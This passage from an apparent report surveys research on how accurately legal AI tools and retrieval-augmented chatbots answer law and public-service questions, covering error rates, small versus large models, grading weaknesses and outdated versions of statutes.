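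A model can misread the law even when it has the right passages. Thomson Reuters's Practical Law tool produced an answer saying that a federal rule on dying declarations could in theory apply to any case, though the rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. LexisNexis's tool described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that both companies' tools gave answers that sounded reasonable but often cited cases that did not support them. A model can also fill a gap from memory when the search has missed the provision it needs.

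### Commercial legal research tools

The Missouri and dying-declaration errors come from the first systematic test of commercial legal tools with retrieval, in which Magesh and colleagues examined LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval cut hallucinations to nearly zero.

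The researchers assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so that they could not later choose questions to suit a result. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar examination courses. Another 70 concerned points where courts disagree or the law has changed, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

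The researchers counted incorrect and misgrounded answers in the failure rate. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false statement. It was misgrounded if it was true but cited a source that did not support it or did not apply, like the 14-day answer that cited section 9 of the Tenancy Act. The researchers classed refusals, and true answers without sources, as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers to 65% of the questions, incomplete answers to 18%, and incorrect or misgrounded answers to 17%. Westlaw's tool gave incorrect or misgrounded answers to 33%, partly because its answers were longer (350 words on average, against 219 for Lexis+ AI) and so had more room for mistakes. Ask Practical Law AI gave such answers to just over one in six questions, but 62% of its answers were incomplete, so more than four in ten of its complete answers were incorrect or misgrounded.

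Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's failures, and reasoning errors contributed to 28%. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%, as it often found useful documents and then misread them. Retrieval also did not stop Westlaw from making up statutory text. It referred to a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure that made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", but the Rules contain no such paragraph. The claim seems to have come from a 1996 court decision that Westlaw had retrieved.

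All three tools failed less often than GPT-4 did without documents on the same questions. That is a fairer test than the one in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which compares the tools' 17% to 33% with a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The 58% comes from the study by Dahl and colleagues, which used different questions, so the gap does not measure the benefit of retrieval. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions on purpose, so their rates do not show how often the tools fail in a lawyer's everyday work.

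### Newer tools

These products have changed since 2024, and *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), a post on the legal research blog beSpacific, warns against applying the old rates to them. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw assistant. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it shows that such errors still occur.

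Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports more favourable results. In July 2025 the company, which evaluates AI products, put 200 research questions from American law firms to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For the quality of their sources, the specialist tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT. Overall, the four AI tools scored 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers working without AI.

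Retrieval was easier than in practice because each question named the jurisdiction to search. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing.

Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer features from LexisNexis and Westlaw on a task closer to citizens' concerns. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. The correct answers came from a survey that government lawyers take six months to compile.

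| System | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best ordinary RAG system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw's tool answered "yes" far too often. For Alaska, it reported a power to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, citing real provisions on recovering food stamps and child support that grant no such power. The LexisNexis tool instead missed most of the laws that exist. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed.

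STARA is a research system that keeps the statute's structure and adds definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each passage before a language model reads it. Its lead in the test suggests that this preparation matters, but some of the researchers who ran the test also built STARA, and Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because its questions were limited to 300 characters.

Checking STARA's apparent errors by hand showed that the official survey was incomplete. Of 181 cases in which STARA seemed to have wrongly said "yes", 135 were real laws that the government lawyers had missed. Counting these as correct raises STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, but in a sample of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw, only five of its answers were correct.

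STARA's remaining errors show the limits of this approach. It presented a Michigan formula for weekly benefits that remains in the state code but applies only to claims from before October 2000. To save computation, it filtered provisions by keyword before the model read them, which removed some relevant ones with unusual wording. It searched only statutes, so it missed rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada set out in regulations or policy documents.

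### Eight systems on two European laws

Commercial tools don't reveal exactly which text their models receive, so it is hard to separate the effect of the search from that of the model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) studied eight systems whose parts they could control. These combined two search methods, BM25 and a vector search model called E5, with four language models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4o and GPT-5. None of the four is a current frontier model, and GPT-5 is a generation behind the OpenAI model in the Thai test.

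The questions come from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark that the same researchers describe in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). It has 149 questions in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on Luxembourg's Civil Code. A GPT-4 model wrote the questions and reference answers from the texts of the laws, and a legal expert reviewed them. Each system cut the law into 600-token passages and gave the model the best ten.

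An automatic checker then split each answer into claims and counted a claim as faulty if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it. The table gives the answer-level rate and, in brackets, the claim-level rate, averaged over the answers.

| System | GDPR | Luxembourg Civil Code |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% (4.6%) | 45.8% (17.9%) |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% (3.4%) | 41.1% (16.4%) |
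| BM25 + GPT-4o | 30.9% (2.9%) | 15.5% (4.1%) |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% (1.5%) | 8.3% (1.2%) |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% (9.5%) | 32.1% (11.2%) |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% (4.7%) | 13.7% (4.7%) |
| E5 + GPT-4o | 20.1% (3.0%) | 9.5% (3.3%) |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% (5.6%) | 22.0% (4.9%) |

Most faulty answers contained a single faulty claim. The worst, from GPT-5 with vector search, contained nine.

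Changing the search method changed the ranking of the models. On the GDPR, GPT-4o had the most faulty answers of the four models with BM25 and the fewest with E5, mainly because its answers were shorter with E5. The share of its claims that were faulty was almost the same (2.9% against 3.0%), but its answers contained 13.5 claims on average with BM25 and 6.9 with E5, so each answer had fewer claims that could be wrong.

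GPT-5's figure rose instead, from 20.1% to 36.2%, because the search found less of the information it needed. BM25's passages contained at least 82% of the content of the GDPR reference answers, and E5's about 66%. GPT-5 apparently filled the gaps from memory. The share of its claims that were correct but absent from the passages rose from 1.6% to 8.6%, and the share that were faulty rose from 1.5% to 5.6%. BM25 may have done better partly because GPT-4 wrote the questions from the law itself, so they probably share more of its vocabulary than a citizen's question would.

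The Civil Code results with BM25 need more caution. The retrieved passages contained about 65% of the reference answers' content for Llama and Mixtral, but about 91% for GPT-4o and GPT-5. The search does not depend on the model that reads the results, so these figures should be nearly equal, as they are for E5 (79% to 81%). Das and colleagues do not explain the difference. The gap between Llama's 45.8% and GPT-5's 8.3% therefore reflects better passages as well as a better model. With E5, where the passages were equally good for all four models, Llama's figure is 32.1% and GPT-5's is 22.0%, and Mixtral and GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.

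Das and colleagues also distinguish contradicted claims from unsupported ones. For example, if the passages include section 12(1) of the Tenancy Act, the claim "the landlord has 21 days" contradicts them. The claim "the landlord must also pay interest on the deposit" is unsupported, because the passages do not mention interest, but another law might require it. Contradicted claims are more serious, since they are wrong whenever the passages are right. With E5, 36.2% of GPT-5's answers on the GDPR had a faulty claim, but only 5.3% had a contradicted one.

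However, the rates for contradicted claims are unreliable. Contradicted claims should be a subset of faulty claims, but for four of the eight systems on the Civil Code, more answers had a contradicted claim than had any faulty claim. With BM25 and GPT-5, 16.6% of answers had a contradicted claim and 8.3% had a faulty one. The two rates cannot be based on the same test. The checker is also poor at spotting contradictions. Among GDPR claims that a legal expert had labelled, it found one of the seven contradictions and raised about 37 false alarms. On the Civil Code it found eight of 24.

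The main rates can be too high or too low. They count true statements the model makes from memory as faulty if neither the passages nor the reference answer contains them. They also miss false answers that repeat a passage that does not apply to the question, such as an answer that gives a 14-day period from section 9.

Das and colleagues also ran six of the systems, leaving out Mixtral, on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert. They conclude that the main trends held. Llama generally remained the weakest model, but GPT-5 lost its lead. Its rate of faulty answers with BM25 on the Civil Code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, and it had more faulty answers than GPT-4o on both laws with both search methods. Part of the rise may come from false-premise questions, which are much more common in the new set and were handled badly by many of the systems.

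## Can a small model run locally match a larger system with retrieval?

Researchers use "small" for models of very different sizes. Branco and colleagues apply it to a Portuguese model with 70 billion parameters, which, with retrieval, did about as well as the Portuguese government's commercial chatbot. Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested five models with 8 billion parameters on Thai law, and these did far worse than larger models even when the researchers gave them the right provisions.

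### The case for small models

Branco and colleagues argue that media coverage has led people to equate a model's size with its ability. A public service chatbot has a narrow, well-defined job, and they liken using a very large model for it to eating dinner with a Swiss Army knife. They draw on a 2025 paper in which a team at the chipmaker Nvidia made a similar case for software agents with narrow tasks.

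Retrieval strengthens the argument for small models. Large models have learned more facts, but a retrieval system can supply them, which would leave a small model with only a few passages to read and explain. A small model also uses less electricity. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) estimated the energy use of 39 models in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. When answering questions about a supplied text, Google's Gemma2 9B used 0.24 watt-hours per question. Mistral Large 2.1, which had the best score, used eight times as much but scored only slightly higher (0.704 out of 1, against 0.693).

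This reasoning assumes that answering a legal question is mainly a matter of having the right text. But a chatbot given section 12 of the Tenancy Act must still work out whether a letter to a tenant about a ruined floor counts as "written notice of the deductions". If small models are bad at that step, retrieval will not make up for their size.

### Knowing, finding and applying the law

The Thai benchmark separates these abilities by having every model answer the same 500 court cases from memory, with a search tool, and with the sections the court used in the prompt. Each search returned the ten closest sections of the law in force on the date of the decision.

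The table shows the average score under each condition, on the Thai bar examiners' ten-point scale. An answer that reaches the court's verdict with acceptable reasoning earns 5 or 6. The last two columns are for the runs with the search tool.

| Model | From memory | With search tool | Sections supplied | Searches per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 | $1.155 |
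| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 6.3 | $0.134 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 | $0.024 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.18 | 5.48 | 6.04 | 17.6 | $0.235 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.35 | 4.93 | 5.83 | 15.8 | $0.120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 7.4 | $0.024 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.66 | 4.57 | 5.16 | 3.4 | $0.011 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.15 | 1.62 | 2.71 | 2.9 | $0.011 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | 1.74 | 1.54 | 2.77 | 0.4 | $0.001 |
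| Pathumma 8B | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.70 | 2.8 | $0.001 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.17 | 0.96 | 2.57 | 0 | under $0.001 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was 6.23 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 when both answered from memory, and 5.47 points behind when both prompts included the sections of law the court used. Supplying the law closed only about an eighth of the gap, and most of the rest comes from how well the models apply the law to the facts. With the sections supplied, models available only through a provider's service reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers, compared with 39% to 79% for models with downloadable weights.

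Small models also have trouble searching. Six of the 33 models scored lower with the search tool than without it, including all five with 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B and two of the Thai 8B models never called the tool, and Typhoon-S called it for only about one case in three. Pathumma searched 2.8 times per case, but its score still fell by a quarter of a point, apparently because it could not use the results.

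A model that doesn't search answers from memory. Even with a search tool available, Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of the sections it cited and OpenThaiGPT 8B invented 23.8%. Nemotron 3 Nano searched only about three times per case, yet its share of invented sections fell from 44.3% to 0.5%. Most of its answers were still poor, with an average score of 1.62.

If a model doesn't use its search tool, an organisation can have a program run the search before the model sees the question, as ordinary RAG systems do. When the models were given the sections, which roughly simulates a perfect search, the five 8B models scored between 1.90 and 2.77. That is lower than the 3.49 that Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest Claude model in the test, scored from memory.

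Somewhat larger models did much better. Qwen3.8 27B exceeds the 20-billion-parameter limit for a small model used here, but an organisation could still run it on its own hardware, since its weights would take up about 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. It scored 5.48 with the search tool, ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5. Parameter count does not explain its score, because Nemotron 3 Nano has about as many parameters and scored 1.62. Qwen3.8 27B searched six times as often as Nemotron 3 Nano and made far better use of the sections supplied to it.

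That comparison is also a reason to be cautious about the 8B results. All five of those models descend from one base model that Alibaba released in 2025, and a newer 8B model might do better.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the best downloadable model in the test. It scored about the same with the search tool (6.39) as with the sections supplied (6.38), so a better search engine would probably not help it. On average, it cited 80% of the sections the court relied on, whereas Gemma 4 31B cited 46%. A larger share of Gemma's citations matched the court's, but extra sections do a citizen less harm than missing ones. DeepSeek was not among the 13 models that the researchers ran on their own machine, which had four data-centre graphics processors.

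### What the answers cost

Akarajaradwong and colleagues calculated the cost of every case from the provider's list price or, for most downloadable models, the public price for hosting the same weights. At those prices, the housing office with 10,000 questions a year would pay about $11,550 for Claude Fable 5.1, $1,340 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $240 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $10 for an 8B model. A tenant's question would cost less than one of these court cases, which have long statements of facts and average 2.4 questions each.

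Choosing the 8B model over DeepSeek would save the office $230 a year and lower the average score by about five points out of ten. These prices don't include a server, so confidentiality and independence from suppliers remain better reasons than cost to run a small local model.

Some mid-sized models also take a long time to answer. With the search tool, Qwen3.8 27B wrote 52,300 tokens per case, mostly because it reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 4,100. At 50 tokens per second, that is 17 minutes against 82 seconds. Everyday questions would need less reasoning, but an organisation planning a live chat service should measure the delay on its own hardware before it chooses a model.

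### What Thai and legal fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected material, might make up for a model's small size. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared each of nine models fine-tuned on Thai or legal text with a reference model, usually the one it was built from. For the four Thai 8B models, the reference was Qwen3-8B, which was built from the same base model as they were.

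The extra training added little knowledge of the law. When answering from memory, Typhoon-S and Pathumma scored about half a point more than Qwen3-8B, THaLLE scored the same, and OpenThaiGPT scored 0.22 less. Among the larger models, only SEA-LION 30B improved noticeably in this setting (by 0.51 points), and it still cited almost none of the sections the courts had relied on.

Extra training affected searching more than it affected answers from memory, and sometimes the effect was harmful. OpenThai 2.0 Legal is a version of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni with extra training on Thai legal text. The original searched 2.9 times per case, and the legal version never searched. The legal version scored lower with the search tool (0.87, against 1.45 for the original) and with the sections supplied (1.92 against 2.78). Their scores for answers from memory differed by only 0.05, so a developer who checked only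 those would have missed the decline.

Z.ai's legal version of GLM 5.3 Flash scored higher than the original with the search tool (5.43 against 4.80) and with the sections supplied (6.48 against 5.89). It also searched more, 16.1 times per case instead of 10.3. From memory it did slightly worse than the original, so the training seems to have taught it to search and apply the law but not the content of the law. Z.ai offers this version only through its own service, so an organisation that has to run its model in-house cannot use it.

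The researchers ran every model with the same prompt and its default settings, so a fine-tuned model might do better with the style of prompt it was trained on. Even so, anyone who fine-tunes a model for legal questions should check afterwards that it still searches.

### A local chatbot against a government's commercial one

In Portugal, Branco and colleagues compared a complete local system with a commercial one, the government chatbot that opened in January 2025 to help people use more than 2,300 public services. The chatbot runs on a large technology company's model and retrieves pages from the government portal, gov.pt. The researchers copied about 2,300 pages from the same portal and built the local system, Evaristo.ai, around Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with further training on Portuguese. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the model fits on a single machine with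 about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Evaristo.ai first retrieves up to ten page or section titles, which the model uses to determine whether the question concerns public services. If it does, the system retrieves up to three pages, weighting keyword and vector search equally, and the model answers from those pages.

The researchers wrote 146 questions. They had picked an answer from the portal for 125 of them, and the other 21 had no answer there. They then made a wordier version of each question, adding the kind of background a citizen might give. For example, "How to communicate an archaeological finding?" became a story about finding old objects on a walk. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 against the reference.

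| System | Short questions | Wordier questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Government chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B from memory | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B from memory | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Gervásio 8B from memory | 2.56 | 2.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B from memory | 2.54 | 2.35 |

The local 70B system led by 0.12 points on the short questions and trailed by 0.04 on the wordier ones, which amounts to a tie. The small lead is even less certain because the judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which the researchers had developed Gervásio 70B, and a judge may give higher scores to answers phrased like its own. It gave its own unaided answers only 3.29, so it did not favour its own family across the board, but a slight bias could produce a lead of 0.12. The builders of the local system also wrote the questions,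 though both systems answered the same ones.

Gervásio 8B with retrieval scored lower than Gervásio 70B without any documents. Retrieving the same pages raised the 70B model's score on short questions by 0.61 and the 8B model's by 0.28. Compression cannot explain the smaller gain, since the 8B model was the only one the researchers ran uncompressed.

Branco and colleagues conclude that models with 32 billion parameters or fewer struggle when a question is embedded in a story, and all such models in their test scored lower on the wordier versions. Their best 70B system also lost 0.17 points, while the government's chatbot lost 0.01. This matters for legal questions because a tenant asking about a deposit will usually first mention the floor they lived on, the landlord and the date they moved out.

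The local system also wrongly classified about 6% of the questions about public services as outside its subject and gave no answer. This is safer than inventing an answer, but the portal had the information. The system correctly declined 86% of the questions that the portal could not answer, some of which the researchers had designed to look answerable.

The test results support running a 70B model locally for questions about public services, where the answer is a passage on a government page. The test did not require the models to combine several provisions or apply an exception to someone's circumstances. Those are the tasks on which the models with downloadable weights fell furthest behind on Thai law.

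### Do small models stick to the text?

A model can have the right provision and still add claims that are not in it. Dalerci and colleagues tested this by giving each model a text and a question, with no search. GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, split each answer into claims and judged which ones the text supported. The score is the share of supported claims, so it measures only whether an answer is grounded in the text.

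| Model size | Average share of claims supported | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.20 to 0.81 |
| 20 to 70 billion | 0.76 | not stated |
| Over 70 billion | 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

The range among the small models matters more than their average. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14.7 billion parameters, scored 0.81, matching the average large model, while SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion, scored 0.20. Every large model got a decent result in this test, but an organisation that wants a small one should test the specific model.

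The models did worst on questions about legislation. Dalerci and colleagues took 129 questions about three laws from the official FAQ pages of German ministries, and gave the models the full text of the law each time, about 5,600 tokens on average. The models averaged 0.54 on these questions, compared with 0.76 on short passages from Wikipedia and from public administration documents.

The length and type of text can greatly affect a small model's results. Qwen3 4B ranked first of all 39 models on a combined score for question answering with short extracts from administrative documents, but 20th with whole laws. The share of its claims that the text supported fell from 0.88 to 0.63. The researchers read some of its answers and found systematic errors with the long legal texts. Four of the small models accept only about 4,000 tokens or fewer, so an average law from the set would not have fit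 in full. The benchmark cuts off the end of a text that is too long.

Some of the drop on legal questions may come from the grading. The judge looked for literal matches and marked down paraphrases and logical inferences, even correct ones. But the models were prompted to make their answers to legal questions understandable to citizens, which requires paraphrase. The ministries' own answers may also contain information that is not in the law. Dalerci and colleagues call the score a coarse indicator for these reasons. The benchmark also includes none of the leading models of late 2026, and its group of small models includes GPT-4o Mini, whose size OpenAI has not published and which users cannot run locally.

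Even so, the order of the size groups is consistent with the results of the test of eight systems on two European laws, where Llama 3.1 8B generally gave the most faulty answers.

### The British test where an 8B model looked competitive

One benchmark's results appear to contradict this. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions people in Britain might ask about benefits, tax, immigration and other government services. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84 out of 1, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2 at 0.81 and just behind Llama 3.3 70B at 0.85.

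To build the test, the researchers copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the government's website. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write questions and reference answers from each page for imaginary people who differed in age, education, income and region. They based the style of the questions on real posts from online forums. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs. The tested models answered from memory, without any documents.

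A language model graded each answer by splitting it into claims and checking each claim against the facts in the reference answer. The score is F1, as in the Thai comparison of cited sections. Here precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, capped at 1.

Llama 3.1 8B did the splitting and checking, so it graded its own answers, which Majithia and colleagues warn may have raised its score. In the test by Branco and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B was the judge and received a score of 3.29, while Llama 3.1 8B received 2.54. Each test may have favored the model used as its judge, and the two models scored level only when the smaller one was the judge.

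The scores also suggest that the 8B grader was lenient. ChatGPT 5.2's median F1 was 0.956. Since recall cannot exceed 1, precision for that median answer must have been at least 0.956 / (2 − 0.956), or about 0.92. Yet its answers contained on average 14 more claims than the reference answers, which were only about 80 words long. Some of the extra claims could be the same facts split more finely, though the researchers found that the pieces rarely overlapped. The grader probably accepted many claims that the reference did not contain. Such leniency raises every model's score and hides the differences between good and bad answers.

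Majithia and colleagues compared 100 outputs from the stages of their grading process with human judgments and found close agreement. A larger hand-labelled set would have let them correct the scores for the grader's errors.

The 8B model's lead over ChatGPT 5.2 is also fragile. ChatGPT 5.2 had the higher median, 0.956 against 0.923. When the researchers put three example answers in the prompt, it also had the higher average, 0.82 against 0.80. They tested the ChatGPT models on a sample of 500 questions and the others on 7,355, so the two averages do not cover the same questions.

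Qwen, a language model, wrote all the reference answers, and three people checked a sample of 100. The researchers assume that each answer fully captures the information on the web page that applies to the imaginary person asking. If Qwen left out a condition, a tested model could lose points for including it but would lose none for omitting it. Government pages also change, so a correct answer today may not match a reference written earlier.

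Finally, gov.uk gives guidance in plain English, and many of the questions ask for the steps of a procedure. The models' training data probably included a great deal of this material, as it did the GDPR. A good result is weak evidence of how an 8B model would handle a little-cited housing Act with its exceptions in a separate subsection.

All the questions had an answer on gov.uk, but the 11 models did not know every answer, and they almost never abstained, whatever their size. Without examples in the prompt, the abstention rate ranged from 0% to 1.4%, and some of those abstentions may be false alarms, because the detector wrongly flags about 0.7% of ordinary answers.

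Their answers also averaged between 5 and 17 more claims than the reference answers, with Llama 3.1 8B adding 8. Each extra claim is another chance for error, as with Westlaw's long answers.

### Where a small model is good enough

The evidence supports using small models for several tasks other than writing the answer, including search. The Thai search tool, which even Claude Fable 5.1 used, ran on an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, and Evaristo.ai retrieved its pages with a 900-million-parameter one. An organisation can keep both the statute collection and the search on modest hardware.

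Small models can also help staff get through documents. In the German benchmark, Phi-4 scored 0.770 for summaries, including those of European Union legislation and Swiss court decisions, while the best model, with 675 billion parameters, scored 0.780. Gemma2 9B came first at picking out a document's main topics. An official can check a summary against the document, which a citizen reading a chatbot's answer will seldom do. The smallest models, Gemma2 2B and two with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote fewer than half of their summaries in German.

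The evidence that the small model matches the larger one is weaker for screening out unsuitable questions. With retrieval, Gervásio 8B declined 97% of 61 questions that a public service should not answer, such as a request to diagnose depression, and the 70B version declined 98%. A model that refused every question would score 100% on this test, and Branco and colleagues do not report how often the 8B model turned away legitimate questions.

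Qwen3 4B's first place suggests that a well-chosen small model can be enough to explain a short passage that someone else has selected. An organisation that uses one should give it only the relevant section, with its exceptions and definitions. The organisation should also check the answers against the text, because models of this size vary widely.

The evidence does not support using a small model to tell a tenant whether the landlord owes the €900. The model would have to combine three provisions, apply them to the tenant's dates, and ask about a letter the tenant has not mentioned. In the Thai test, which set similar problems, every 8B model averaged below 3 points out of 10, even with the right sections in the prompt. An organisation that is not allowed to send such questions to an outside service would do better with one of the newer models of about 27 billion parameters or more. It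 should also have a person check the answers, because even Qwen3.8 27B averaged only 5.48 with search.

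## Which citizens' questions go wrong most often?

Chatbots have the most documented trouble with questions about past events and local rules. Two models reached the right result on only 24% and 40% of questions about German provisions that had changed after the models' training ended. Ten models with web search correctly answered 66% of questions about national governments' rules and services and 57% of those about local ones. False premises, missing facts and the language of the question also cause errors, but the evidence on these is thinner. No study has tested all five on the same questions, so nobody can rank them exactly.

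### The event lies in the past

The law in force when an event happened usually governs it. Suppose a tenant returned the keys on 1 December 2024 and asks in 2026 how long the landlord had to return the deposit. The imaginary Tenancy Act allowed 28 days at the time, so a chatbot that relies on today's section 12 gives the wrong deadline. However, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that a newer provision can apply to an earlier event, for example to fill a gap in the old law or to protect people's rights better. A model therefore has to work out which event matters legally before it can choose a version of the law.

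Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked how often Thai law had changed after a court applied it. They compared the sections cited in 156,650 decisions from four courts with the text in force on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had since changed or disappeared. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions begin in 2016.

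A decision enters that count if even one section it cites has changed, so the risk for any one provision is lower. In the benchmark that the researchers built from such decisions, 71% of the cases cite law that has changed, but 65% of the individual citations still match today's text. The risk is also lower for recent events. More than 80% of the Supreme Court's decisions from the 2020s still match current law, whereas half of the cases from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years. A question about a letter that a landlord sent last month is therefore much less risky than one about an inheritance from 2012.

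To measure the effect of the wording, the researchers gave 13 models with downloadable weights the sections the court had applied, once as worded on the day of the decision and once as worded today. Each model answered all 1,670 cases three times with each wording.

| What has happened to the cited law since the decision | Cases | Points lost (of 10) by reading today's text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 487 | 0.01 |
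| New wording, same rule | 331 | 0.00 |
| New rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repeal | 424 | 0.79 |

The loss for amended law as a whole is 0.25 points, the weighted average of the second and third rows ((331 × 0 + 428 × 0.45) / 759). The loss is larger for repealed sections because their text is no longer in the statute book and so can't be given to the model.

The third row includes changes that look trivial. The Thai Bankruptcy Act once said that "the two preceding sections" did not affect buyers who had acted in good faith. A 1999 amendment replaced those words with "section 115", which ended protection for buyers whose purchase a court had revoked under section 114. By contrast, an amendment to the rule on dividing property after a divorce replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" and kept the equal shares.

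The researchers also measured the size of each amendment by comparing all the three-character sequences in the old and new texts. If T(a) and T(b) are the two sets of sequences, the distance is

d = 1 − |T(a) ∩ T(b)| / |T(a) ∪ T(b)|

which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no sequence in common. For section 12(1) of the Tenancy Act, the change from 28 to 14 days leaves 68 sequences in common out of 76, so d is 0.11. That is almost the same as the median for Thai amendments that changed only the wording (0.10), yet it halves the landlord's time. Larger amendments did cost the models more on average, but a developer cannot decide from the size of an edit whether it is safe to ignore.

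The case of the sister who claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund shows why such errors are hard to notice. After the court's decision, an amendment added siblings to the heirs but kept the section number, 77 quater. A model that reads the amended 2015 text therefore cites the right section and reports it accurately, but gives the wrong result. Counting correct section numbers barely detects such errors. In the 428 cases with a new rule, the overlap between the model's citations and the court's (F1) fell by only 0.04 when the model had today's text.

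Reading the wrong version of a law usually weakened a model's reasoning without reversing its verdict. With today's text, the models agreed with the court in 57.6% of the cases on amended law, against 59.2% with the old text. For repealed law the figures were 53.9% and 58.4%. Better models tended to lose more. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while Pathumma 8B lost nothing on amended law. This is probably because the wrong text can mislead a model only if the model uses the supplied text well. The researchers did not run this comparison on the leading proprietary models.

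French tax law is an extreme case, because parliament amends it every year and the article numbers stay the same. Under article 219 of the tax code, the standard rate of corporate tax was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The code's articles have averaged 5.7 versions each, and article 81, on tax-exempt income, has had 94. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, asked 11 models 209 mostly obscure questions about amounts and rates that applied on a given date. A program checked each answer for the right article and the right number. The models answered 3.0% of the questions correctly from memory and 2.7% when given the current wording of the right article.

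Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary tax questions, because Cymbler and colleagues excluded every question that any model answered correctly in four attempts and kept only one question whose answer still appears in today's text. The same models answered 98.3% correctly when a search supplied the version for the right date. Even Gemma 3 27B, which an organisation could run itself, reached 95.2%. The questions were therefore easy to answer from the right text, but today's text contained a plausible wrong number. The search was easier than it would be in practice, because 84% of the questions contained the article number, which a taxpayer would rarely know.

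A model can get a question wrong because the law changed after its training, or because the answer depends on an older version of the law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a German study, has 115 questions of the first kind and 197 of the second. In one of the first kind, a tenant received a notice of termination in February 2025 and objected by email, and the landlord replied that the objection needed a handwritten signature. That was the law until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. In one of the second kind, a police officer ordered a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but would have been lawful after the law changed in August of that year.

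The table shows how often the models reached the right result. For the older versions, it covers the 113 questions that depend on a single provision.

| Model | What the question depends on | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Amendment after training | 24% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Amendment after training | 40% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35% | 64% |
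| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 50% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Older version | 37% | 40% |

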